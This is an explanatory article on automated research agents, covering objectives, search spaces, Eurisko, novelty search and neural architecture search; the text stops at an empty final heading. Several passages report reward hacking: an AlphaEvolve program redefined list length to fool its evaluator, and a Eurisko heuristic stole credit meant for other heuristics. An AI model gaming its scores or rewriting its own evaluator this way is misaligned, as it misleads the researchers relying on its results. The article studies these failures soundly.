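# Can automated research agents revise their own objectives or search beyond a fixed search space?

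## The fixed parts of a research loop

An automated research agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that does some of a researcher's work with little or no human help between steps. It works in a research loop, a cycle in which it proposes an idea, runs an experiment, reads the result and uses it to choose what to try next. Researchers have built loops that tune machine-learning models, look for mathematical constructions and predict the toxicity of chemicals. Loops also attract interest because one whose experiments improve AI systems might in time improve the systems that run it, including the means of making later improvements. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

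In most research loops, people decide in advance how candidates are scored and which candidates the agent may try. Researchers disagree about whether these two constraints are what limits the loops, and about whether an agent could or should loosen them itself. Part of the disagreement is about wording, since "revising the objective" and "leaving the search space" can each refer to several different acts.

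### The parts and who sets them

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) describes a simple loop in which a coding agent designs a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, for molecular data. The agent (OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.4) inspects the current design and earlier results, makes one change to a training script, trains the new network for five minutes and measures its error on validation data. It keeps the change if the error falls and reverts it otherwise. One run consists of about 100 such experiments.

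The research goal is what the people running the loop want, in this case to know which designs suit molecules, and they may never write it down in full. The objective is the computable scoring function that the loop maximizes or minimizes, here the validation error. Error after five minutes of training is a proxy objective because it stands in for the goal but matches it imperfectly. The search space is the set of candidates that the loop can propose, and the proposer is whatever generates them, here the language model. The evaluator is the test, program, model or person that scores each candidate, and the loop applies a rule to that score to keep or discard the candidate.

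People normally set nearly all the parts of a research loop. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models rewrite programs and an evolutionary procedure selects among them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) explains that users provide a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function, and that AlphaEvolve cannot modify the function. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) adds that users also mark which block of code can be edited and write the prompt, which shapes the edits the model is likely to suggest. So an AI developer supplies the model, but the user steers it. A fixed evaluator need not be handwritten. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied, an AI assistant drafted the evaluation function from the user's description, and the user tested and corrected the draft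 before the run began.

The rule for keeping candidates deserves more attention than it gets. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a loop that keeps a change only if it beats the current best. This is greedy hill-climbing, so the loop discards any change that would help only in combination with a later one. The paper finds that the rule also affects which hypotheses the agent tries. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead keeps an archive, a grid that sorts programs by their features and holds the fittest program in each cell, so a mediocre program of an unusual kind can survive and have descendants. Under either rule, a single score usually decides which candidates survive. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) audited 21 systems in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* and found that a single score governed retention,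 ranking or continuation in 17 of them, though they caution against reading that share as a prevalence estimate.

A research loop usually sits inside a second one. The inner loop searches for candidates under the current objective, while the outer loop changes the objective, the search space or the search method. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who acted as the outer loop for AlphaEvolve. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, many of which were restarts or variants of the same problem.

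### Four senses of revising the objective

Suppose a laboratory scores candidate drugs on two measures: activity, which is how strongly a compound acts on its biological target, and drug-likeness, which is how far it has the general properties of a usable medicine. The mildest revision of this objective is to reweight the two scores so that drug-likeness counts for more, without adding a new measurement.

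A larger step is to write new proxies for an unchanged goal. The laboratory might add a test for liver damage because it notices that its two scores miss something it cared about all along. In the AlphaEvolve study, one of the mathematicians worked with the development team to do this for a problem about slicing edges with as few hyperplanes as possible. The search couldn't tell from the number of hyperplanes whether it was getting closer, so they devised a partial score that gave credit for slicing most of the edges and a steep penalty for the ones missed. Software can do this too. Wang and colleagues describe goal-md, an open-source project in which the agent builds its own scoring function from a plain-language goal before the optimization starts.

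*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a system that ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter language model for a public reasoning competition. Worker agents tried out training recipes, and between rounds a "meta agent" rewrote the instructions for the next round. In the third round, the best internal score rose from 0.84 to 0.93, but the competition's leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The meta agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score. The following round ended at 0.89 internally and 0.86 on the leaderboard. The paper presents this as a loop revising the rules of its own search. That description is fair for the search rules, but the goal did not change, and people had already written into the meta agent's frozen instructions that the leaderboard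 was authoritative and that a gap between the two scores was a signal to watch. The result also comes from a single campaign that nobody has yet replicated, and the leaderboard gain after the change was only 0.01.

Choosing a different problem requires a judgment about which problems are worth the effort. The laboratory might, for example, drop its biological target and attack the disease by another route. Some systems already make choices of this kind. The AI Scientist, a pipeline that Wang and colleagues discuss, generates its own research ideas before it writes and runs the experiments. Finally, the laboratory could change its goal and decide that it wants a patentable compound more than a treatment. No score inside the loop can show whether that is an improvement, because the standard for improvement has changed.

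### Three ways past a search space

The molecular transformer study also included a comparison condition without a language model. Its search space covered three to eight layers, widths from 128 to 512 in steps of 32, two to eight attention heads, four activation functions and two attention patterns, for at most 4,368 designs. Extending this space would mean widening a range, for example to allow twelve layers, or adding a building block, such as a fifth activation function, that no search among the original four could produce. The agent in the main condition edited the training script directly, so it was not limited to preset ranges or a list of building blocks.

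A fixed search space can be large. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) defined a search space for detecting collisions in dashcam video with six pretrained feature extractors, five encoders and a handful of other choices, giving 108,000 combinations, excluding continuous settings. Two language-model agents completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days. Even if every experiment had used a different combination, they would have covered less than a tenth of the combinations.

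A search space made of code also has limits. In the ranking-function study, the editable block receives only a fixed list of numerical features, so the agent cannot write a ranking that depends on some other property of the object.

### Expressible and reachable

A candidate is expressible if the search space contains it, and reachable if the system would find it within its budget. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, Wiggins (2006) separated the rules for what belongs to a space from the rules for how a searcher moves through it and the rules for what is valuable. A concept can therefore belong to the space even though the searcher's moves never produce it. Wiggins argues that if the space holds nothing of value, one has to change the membership rules or the evaluation. If it holds valuable things that the searcher never reaches, the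 usual remedy is to search differently. In practice, the two failures are hard to tell apart because the score stops rising in both cases. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) goes further and treats the difference as one of degree, since a strong search bias can exclude a region about as effectively as a hard constraint.

Free-form code nearly removes the first limit but not the second. A general-purpose programming language can express any computation, and therefore almost any design. But if an edit has only 20 symbols, with 50 plausible options for each, there are about 10<sup>34</sup> possible edits, and the loop has time for 100 experiments. These loops work at all because a language model mostly proposes edits that resemble sensible code, but this also means it rarely proposes unusual designs. If the model has a probability *p* of proposing a given design on each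 attempt, the chance of seeing that design in *N* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For a one-in-a-million design, the chance in 100 attempts is about one in ten thousand. Feedback improves the odds only if there are intermediate steps that raise the score and the loop keeps them.

AlphaEvolve has been used on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Experienced users found that it did worse when they asked for the arrangement of spheres directly than when they asked for a time-limited search program that improved an arrangement. Python can express the same arrangements in both cases, so the request affected which ones the system found.

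New building blocks matter even when they don't let a system express anything new. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, measure a task by the length of the shortest solution that a system can discover within a given budget, and set that length to infinity if the system finds none. A new concept or function is worth adding if it shortens solutions across a family of tasks by more than the length of its own definition, and if it makes the length finite for some tasks where it was infinite. In a language that can already express everything, this second effect means only that the system can now find solutions it could already express but couldn't discover within the budget.

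### Four compounds

The limits set by the objective are easy to confuse with those set by the search space. To illustrate the difference, suppose the laboratory's loop can assemble compounds A, B and C from its stock of chemical fragments, but D needs a fragment that is not in stock.

| Compound | Activity | Drug-likeness | In the search space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | yes |
| B | 7 | 6 | yes |
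| C | 5 | 7 | yes |
| D | 8 | 8 | no |

If the objective scores only activity, the loop picks A, a potent compound that would make a poor medicine. Adding drug-likeness with equal weight gives A 10 points, B 13 and C 12, so the loop picks B. If activity has weight *w* and drug-likeness 1 − *w*, the loop picks C when *w* is below 1/3, B when *w* is between 1/3 and 5/7, and A when *w* is above 5/7. No weighting yields D, which the loop can pick only if the search space is enlarged.

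A larger space is not enough by itself. If the missing fragment is in stock but the objective is still activity alone, the loop returns A, which scores 9 to D's 8. D wins only when the weight on activity drops below 7/8. An experimenter who made only one of these changes would miss D and might conclude that the change was useless. The example also assumes that the loop tests every compound it can express, which it will do with four compounds but not with a realistic chemical space.

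### Reward hacking and held-out tests

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that does not serve the research goal. It can happen without any intent to deceive if the objective differs from the goal and the search is strong enough to find the difference. One of the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve reported that an evolved program had defined a new type of list and redefined its length, so that the evaluation function counted something other than what its author intended. Bäuerle and colleagues call such hacks a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, even though a separate AI critic looked for known loopholes before each run. Some builders forbid the obvious hacks. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), where an agent writes models meant to be easy to interpret, the prompt tells the agent not to write in the answers to the interpretability tests without building a model.

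The standard check is a held-out test, which the loop can neither see nor optimize against. If the objective rises and the held-out result does not, the gain is probably specific to the objective. How much the test proves depends on how separate it is from the loop and its objective. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), an audit reruns the winning configuration with fresh random seeds after the loop has stopped. This exposes a lucky run but would not expose a badly chosen measure, because the audit uses the same measure. Shi and colleagues describe their leaderboard score as held-out, yet their system read the leaderboard every round and used it to guide the search. Their score is more informative than the internal score but less informative than a test used only once, at the end. Changing the evaluator raises a similar problem, because a system could improve its results by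 making the evaluation easier. To prevent this, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) proposes testing any such change on an independent suite.

### Competing answers

Wang and colleagues emphasize the objective, arguing that a loop that keeps whatever raises one number gets better at raising that number, while it becomes harder to see how that number relates to the broader aim. The experience of AlphaEvolve users also suggests that the objective matters, since they spent much of their effort finding out how to specify what they wanted.

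Cao and Yang attribute the limit mainly to the search space. They say current systems recombine concepts people have given them and rarely add their own, and that judging the value of a new concept is also difficult.

On another view, neither constraint is the main limit. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey work up to June 2026 and find that AI systems are strong on structured tasks with external checks but fragile on novel ideas and scientific judgement. These weaknesses would make it hard for an agent to use any freedom it was given. Shi and colleagues stress compute. They roughly estimate that one experiment at the scale of their 30-billion-parameter model takes about a thousand times as much compute as one on the small models common in public demonstrations, which makes it impractical to average out noise by repeating experiments.

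Others hold that some parts should stay fixed even if that lowers performance. Shi and colleagues froze the evaluation and the meta agent's governing instructions to keep results comparable and prevent the goal from drifting. Wang and colleagues want outside control over standards to protect scientific validity. The more general safety argument is that an agent that can rewrite its evaluator can also remove the check that would have shown the rewrite was bad. This is a claim about what people should permit, and someone could accept it and still believe that the objective, the search space, judgement or compute currently limits the results.

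## Early attempts to free the objective: Eurisko and novelty search

The danger that a program will undo its own evaluation predates language models. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) described a program of the same name that could rewrite the rules it used to judge its discoveries. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) instead removed progress towards the goal from the score. Both attempts loosened something that people normally fix in a research loop, but both left more fixed than these short descriptions suggest.

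### The Automated Mathematician

Eurisko grew out of the Automated Mathematician (AM), which Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford University in 1976. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that Lenat wanted a program that did not aim at a particular result, because an earlier one he had built to reproduce a single known result could do nothing else. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try. One heuristic advised looking for examples of a new concept, and another advised generalizing a concept that had few examples. Others rated how interesting each result was. AM therefore had no target theorem, but it did have an objective, set by heuristics it could not change.

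AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether an object was an instance of the concept. The test for a set of sets, for example, checked that the object and all its elements were sets. To generalize this, AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout. It treated the new code as the definition of a related concept, then looked for examples and for patterns among them.

By this route AM went from sets to natural numbers, addition, multiplication, divisors and primes, and arrived at a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Lenat discounted part of this because AM's starting concepts included the multiset, a collection that can contain repeats, which is already the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic. After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.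 The share of useful concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, according to Johnson.

### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets no longer suited number theory, and adding new ones by hand helped only slightly. In Eurisko, he therefore stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so that one heuristic could examine, change or replace another, including the heuristics for judging what was worth pursuing.

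Eurisko had a heuristic for generalizing anything it had used often and successfully, and it applied this to another heuristic, H12. It changed an "and" to an "or" in the test for whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than the original, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, followed each with only some probability, and recorded how they performed. A rule against replacing "and" with "or" in such tests survived.

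Each heuristic had a worth, a number up to 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been. A March 1981 run log (Lenat, 1981) shows tasks labelled with the heuristic that would receive credit. One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it collected credit that other heuristics had earned.

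Blocking that one trick would not have been enough, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Another heuristic was to delete all machine-written heuristics, and the problem ended only because that heuristic happened to be among the first Eurisko deleted. Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code that ordered its tasks, but he reports that its attempts always produced bugs.

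### Eurisko's results and Lenat's share in them

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. Each ship had about 50 settings with roughly ten values each, which gave something like 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, which guided further alterations. After some 10,000 battles it had a fleet of 96 ships, most slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. That fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet after the organizers changed the rules.

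Much of Eurisko's advantage came from loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew's size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat was content with this because his goal was to win the tournament. If he had wanted ideas for a real navy, the same designs would have been reward hacking.

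After every 12 hours or so of machine time, Lenat went through Eurisko's results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. A person was therefore acting as an outer loop, correcting the scores throughout some 1,300 hours of computing.

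The results in mathematics were weaker. In about 500 hours Eurisko examined another thousand concepts, of which 200 proved interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Eurisko did better in chip design, where it found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. Lenat argued that people had explored mathematics thoroughly but had hardly explored Traveller or chip design. Another possible explanation is that in those two fields the program could test its candidates against something other than its own criteria for what was interesting. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

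### Why the programs seemed to work

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, trace the programs' successes and difficulties to the relationship between how a concept is written (its form) and what it means (its content). Lenat had already made much of this argument. Common mathematical functions are short in Lisp, so a small change to the code for one useful concept often gives the code for another. AM was searching among small Lisp programs, which made its success look, in Lenat's words, "much more like a fluke". As AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of edit rarely produced anything useful.

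Heuristics were even harder to modify, because many contained blocks of code more than a page long. When Lenat first let heuristics modify one another, the results were terrible. He made progress by dividing each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Edits then began to produce valid heuristics. Eurisko also had to keep adding new types of parts, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

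If this account is right, letting a program rewrite its judging rules helped little until the representation made good rules reachable. But the evidence for this account is thin. Lenat admitted that his argument was circular, since he had drawn his criteria for a suitable domain from the cases they were meant to explain. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that the programs had not led to the automated super-mathematicians some had expected.

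### Deceptive objectives and the search for novelty

Eurisko had trouble because its heuristics could tamper with the score, but a score can also mislead a search without any tampering. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls an objective deceptive when following it leads away from the goal, typically because it doesn't reward the intermediate steps. Its example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer has to push both fingers further in to get them out, so anyone who measured progress by how far the fingers had come out would reject the move that works.

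Suppose a robot must reach a target just behind a wall, and the only way around the wall starts in the opposite direction. If the objective is closeness to the target, robots that stop against the wall score best. A robot that sets off along the correct route scores worse, so the search discards it. The search space contains the solution, but the objective makes it hard to reach.

Researchers in evolutionary computation, which improves candidates by repeated variation and selection, had already tried to reduce deception by keeping populations diverse, training on a graded series of tasks or scoring several objectives at once. Lehman and Stanley object that these methods still rely on objectives and can fail when the objectives are uninformative. Their definition of deception is loose, though. They count a problem as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal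 in a reasonable time, which could also result from a poor encoding or badly chosen settings.

Novelty search rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The experimenter first chooses a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a maze robot, it can be the coordinates of the place where the robot stops. The program runs each candidate and compares its description with those of the current population and with an archive of descriptions from earlier in the run. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper that combines novelty search with an ordinary objective, defines the novelty of a candidate *x* as its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

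ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, μ<sub>*k*</sub>)]

Here μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>*k*</sub> are the nearest descriptions, and the experimenter chooses *k* by trial and error. The highest-scoring candidates become the parents of the next generation.

Suppose *k* is 3 and one robot stops against the wall, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours. Its novelty is their average, 2. A second robot stops in an empty corridor, at distances of 9, 12 and 15, so its novelty is 12. The search breeds from the second robot even if it stopped further from the target. Once several robots have stopped in that corridor, novelty scores there fall and the search moves elsewhere. The archive keeps the search from treating an old location as new after the population has left it. Designers of self-modifying agents have since used archives to keep earlier versions available.

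In a deceptive maze, Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search produced successful robots in significantly fewer evaluations than a search scored on the objective. In a second experiment, simulated two-legged robots walked significantly further with controllers produced by novelty search. They explain that many different controllers produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than controllers. The number of simple behaviours is also limited, so the search has to move on to more complex ones once these run out.

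The method still has an objective, which is novelty itself, so the experimenter has to check separately whether a robot has reached the target.

### From mazes to research

The argument for using novelty search in research is that ambitious objectives guide a search poorly. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its gradient (the direction in which the score improves). Greedy loops are especially prone to this problem. However, the maze result shows only that novelty can guide a search better than one particular objective, in a setting where behaviour takes little compute to simulate and success is easy to recognize.

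The main obstacle is choosing the behaviour description. In a maze, two coordinates are enough because the experimenter knows that position matters. The equivalent for a loop that designs neural networks is much less clear. If the description were a network's size and error, the search would be rewarded for collecting bad networks of every size. If it were the text of the training script, a trivial rewrite could count as new. Whoever writes the description has to decide which differences matter, and that takes much of the judgment that would otherwise go into the objective. Even with a good description, the value of a new idea may become clear only through later work, a difficulty that Cao and Yang call the verifier gap.

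Computing time is another problem. If each number in the description has ten distinguishable values, two numbers give 100 possible behaviours and six give a million. At five minutes of training per experiment, a million experiments would take one machine more than nine years. Larger descriptions do not always make novelty search fail, since Lehman and Stanley found that their maze result held when they added dimensions to the behaviour space. But *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a student project, tried mazes without outer walls and found that a blend of novelty and objective was more efficient than either alone. A student project is weak evidence, but the result makes sense, because a robot in open space can keep finding new places to stop without getting any closer to the target.

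Woolley and Stanley put a person back into the search. A user selects interesting behaviours on screen, and novelty search helps supply new ones. Nobody has to define in advance what counts as interesting, but the search then depends on human attention, much as Eurisko depended on Lenat's regular weeding.

### What counts as open-ended

Lehman and Stanley took inspiration from natural evolution, which keeps producing new forms without a final objective. Researchers call such processes open-ended. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) define a system as open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. The output is novel if, however much the observer has seen, there are always later products that are harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the history makes any given later product easier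 to predict. Pure noise is not open-ended because a longer history eventually stops improving the observer's predictions, and a system that repeats itself doesn't qualify either because its output stops being surprising.

A process can meet both conditions of this definition without producing anything of value. One example is a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by one at each step with equal probability. At step *t*, the best forecast of the number's position at a later step *T* is its current position, and the expected squared error is *T* − *t*. This error grows with *T* and shrinks as the observer sees more steps, so the walk is both novel and learnable. A sensible observer might not care about the number's position, but then the choice of observer determines what counts as interesting, just as the choice of behaviour description does in novelty search.

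## Neural architecture search: from preset search spaces to free-form code

Neural architecture search uses a program to look for a good neural network design. Researchers ran such searches for years before language models could write the code, first in small spaces they defined by hand and later in spaces that allow almost any program. The objective changed much less and was usually accuracy or error on a benchmark. The field therefore has a long record of what happens when researchers widen the search space but keep roughly the same objective.

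### Space, strategy and estimate

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter's survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes every method by its search space, its search strategy (how it chooses which design to try next) and its performance estimate (how it predicts a design's quality without training it in full).

Most classical work used a cell-based space, in which the program designs one small block of layers, called a cell, and a fixed outline repeats that cell many times to make a network. In NAS-Bench-201 (Dong and Yang, 2020), for example, a cell has four nodes that hold intermediate results, with an edge from each node to every later one, for six edges in total. On each edge the program places one of five operations: a large convolution, a small convolution, average pooling, a plain copy or nothing. This gives 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 possible cells, none of which can contain an attention layer.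 Dong and Yang fixed the number of cells in the network, the points where the image shrinks and the training recipe. The space is small enough that they trained every cell in it, so anyone can look up how close a search came to the best one.

Search strategies differ in how they use past results. Evolutionary methods mutate the better designs. DARTS, a 2018 method, puts a weighted mixture of all the candidate operations on every edge, adjusts the mixture by gradient descent while the network trains, and then keeps the operation with the largest weight on each edge. Methods for estimating a design's performance range from a short training run to weight sharing, in which one large network contains all the candidates and each candidate uses part of its weights. Weight sharing saves a lot of computation, but a design may rank differently when it is trained separately.

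### Random search as a control

Random search draws designs from the same space but doesn't learn from the results, so comparing a search strategy with it shows how much the strategy adds. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) combined random search with the weight sharing used in DARTS. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the designs it found had an average test error of 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS. On a language-modelling benchmark, random search did slightly better than the published DARTS result. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2020) found that the leading methods performed on average about as well as random selection, and that weight sharing distorted the ranking of candidates. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2020) compared eight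 methods with randomly drawn designs on five datasets. Many methods barely beat the average random design, and the training recipe and the hand-designed outline of the network mattered more than the cell.

One explanation is that the people who defined the space had already removed most of the bad designs. When one design in twenty is good enough, 50 random draws include at least one of them 92% of the time, and no strategy can improve on that by much. In that case, most of the credit belongs to whoever chose the operations and the outline. However, a poor strategy in a rich space would also look no better than random search, so we can't tell which explanation is right from near-parity alone.

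The best cell in NAS-Bench-201 is known, so search results can be compared with the best possible score. *Structuring Open-Ended NAS* (Sakuma, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) collects results on CIFAR-100, a harder image set with 100 classes. ResNet, a standard hand-designed network, scored 70.9%. Random search over 500 cells averaged 71.0% and an evolutionary method 71.8%, with a spread of about one point between runs. DARTS fell to 15.6%, far below random search. Several later gradient methods reached 73.5%, the score of the best cell in the space. Strategy mattered, since the best cell scored about two and a half points above random search. But no search within this space could beat ResNet by more than 2.7 points.

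The choice of search method can matter more in larger spaces. *Can Weight Sharing Outperform Random Architecture Search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared efficient weight-sharing search with random search on progressively larger and harder spaces for image classification and object detection. Results varied by problem, but the efficient methods substantially outperformed random search on some large, realistic tasks.

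### AutoML-Zero: starting from basic operations

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to remove most of the human design from the search space. Each candidate was a whole learning algorithm, written as a short program with three parts that set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from the answer. Each line applied one of about 65 mathematical operations, such as adding two vectors or multiplying a matrix by a vector, to numbered memory slots. The space had no layers or ready-made gradient descent. An evolutionary search started from empty programs, mutated them and scored each by its accuracy on small tasks.

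In this space, good algorithms can be as rare as one in 10<sup>12</sup>, even for problems as simple as linear regression, so a billion random draws would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. Evolutionary search still found them, and then built a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each weight should change. On two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, the best evolved algorithm was 84.1% accurate, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

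The contrast with random search is therefore sharpest where people have curated the space least. But AutoML-Zero's freedom took a lot of compute, because the search spent most of its effort rediscovering techniques that researchers already knew. People also chose the three-part structure, the list of operations and the tasks. AutoML-Zero could express far more than a cell-based search, but within its budget it found only small algorithms for small problems.

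### ASI-Arch and linear attention

With language models, researchers could search a space of code without starting from scratch. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, ASI-Arch, and presents it as a move from "automated optimization" to "automated innovation".

They applied it to linear attention. In an ordinary transformer, each token (a word or part of a word) looks back at every earlier token, so the cost grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead summarizes the earlier text in a memory of fixed size, and the cost grows only in proportion to length. DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline, keeps a matrix *S* and corrects it at each token:

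*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + β<sub>*t*</sub> (*v*<sub>*t*</sub> − *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub>*k*<sub>*t*</sub>) *k*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>T</sup>

The key *k*<sub>*t*</sub> acts as an address, and *v*<sub>*t*</sub> is the value to store there. The term in brackets is the difference between that value and what the memory currently returns, and β<sub>*t*</sub> sets how much of the difference to correct.

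Three language-model agents run the loop. The Researcher picks one of the ten best designs so far as a parent and four of the next forty as references, then writes a new design and its rationale together. A check compares the rationale with the five most similar earlier rationales and rejects superficial variants. The Engineer trains the network, repairs crashing code, and stops any run more than twice as slow as the baseline. It also discards designs whose training loss falls more than 10% below the baseline, assuming they leak future tokens into the prediction. The Analyzer compares the result with those of related designs and writes up what seems to have caused the difference.

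The system also uses the Analyzer's summary of a design's weaknesses to search a knowledge base of human research. Xu and colleagues built it by condensing about 100 papers on linear attention into roughly 150 entries, each giving a technique, its background and the situation it suits. The Researcher receives the three closest entries for the next round.

The objective is the average of three terms:

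fitness = (1/3) × [σ(Δ<sub>loss</sub>) + σ(Δ<sub>benchmark</sub>) + judge]

The first two terms measure the improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark accuracy. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out, so very large improvements add little extra fitness. The third term is a language model's rating of the design's novelty, efficiency, complexity and elegance, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rating scale gives DeltaNet 5 points out of 10 and a successor, Gated DeltaNet, the full 10. If σ is 0.5 when nothing improves, as with a standard sigmoid, a design that matches DeltaNet on both measurements has a fitness of 0.48 with a rating of 5 and 0.67 with a rating of 10. A separate rule requires candidates to beat DeltaNet on the measurements before they can advance, which limits the effect of an inflated rating.

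After about 900 experiments, the measured terms had flattened and the judge's influence on the ranking grew. Xu and colleagues intended this, to favour more refined and varied designs late in the search. The objective's balance therefore shifted towards a language model's judgements during the run, although its formula stayed the same.

### What ASI-Arch's 105 designs amount to

The search ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The researchers retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, and 105 scored above both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet in the paper's own comparison at that size. The paper calls these 105 results state-of-the-art. Some of the 105 share a name and have similar designs, so the number of distinct ideas is smaller.

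Five designs advanced to training at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best averaged 52.01% over 14 accuracy benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human-designed competitor from a neighbouring family. The weakest scored 0.07 points above DeltaNet, which put it below Mamba2.

Most of the winner's gain came from benchmarks that had guided the search. It beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those, but by only 0.25 on six benchmarks that the search had not used. (Mamba2 scored slightly below DeltaNet on the same six.) The comparison is also noisy. Gated DeltaNet, which was designed to improve on DeltaNet and sets the top of the judge's scale, scored 0.58 points below it, mostly because it lost 6.6 points on one set of yes-or-no questions. Since a single benchmark can move the average by half a point, the winner's overall lead of 0.97 points suggests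 an improvement but doesn't establish one.

Rankings also changed with scale. The design with the highest benchmark score at 20 million parameters beat the Gated DeltaNet baseline by 4.1 points at that size but by only 1.3 points at 340 million. The best design at 340 million led the baseline by 2.5 points, up from 0.4 at the smaller size. Small-scale experiments were good at finding designs that beat the baseline but poor at identifying the best one.

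At 1.3 billion parameters, the five finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet, needed 42% to 99% more memory and processed input text at little more than half its speed. All the networks were trained on the same number of tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation per token. Speed affected the objective only through the judge's assessment and the rule against very slow runs, so the search did little to favor efficient designs.

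ASI-Arch was not limited to a preset list of building blocks, but it stayed within an architecture family that people had chosen. Its instructions required sub-quadratic complexity, processing in chunks, unchanged inputs and outputs, and the class name DeltaNet. The best designs mostly added several parallel paths to DeltaNet, with gates that control how much each path contributes. A language model classified the origin of the design components, attributing 51.7% to the store of papers, 38.2% to analysis of earlier experiments and 10.1% to ASI-Arch's own invention. Among the 105 successful designs, the invented share was only 6.6%. These labels are rough, but they agree with another count in the paper, which shows that the successful designs relied on familiar gates and convolutions and seldom used exotic mechanisms.

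Some of the findings transferred to other architecture families. The system turned patterns in the 105 designs into general rules and used them to modify three other linear-time architectures at 340 million parameters. Accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, which resembles DeltaNet, by 0.35 points for Mamba2, and by 0.14 points for HGRN2.

Xu and colleagues later ran the search twice more with a different language model, stopping after 120 results each time. The best scores rose in much the same way in both runs. This makes it less likely that the search succeeded by luck, but someone, preferably another group, would still need to retrain the winning design with new random seeds to confirm the 0.97-point gain. Xu and colleagues also replaced the hand-picked store of papers with one that an AI research tool had assembled, and the search did about as well. So the search may not need people to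 select the human-written papers it draws on.

### From architectures to data and training methods: ASI-Evolve

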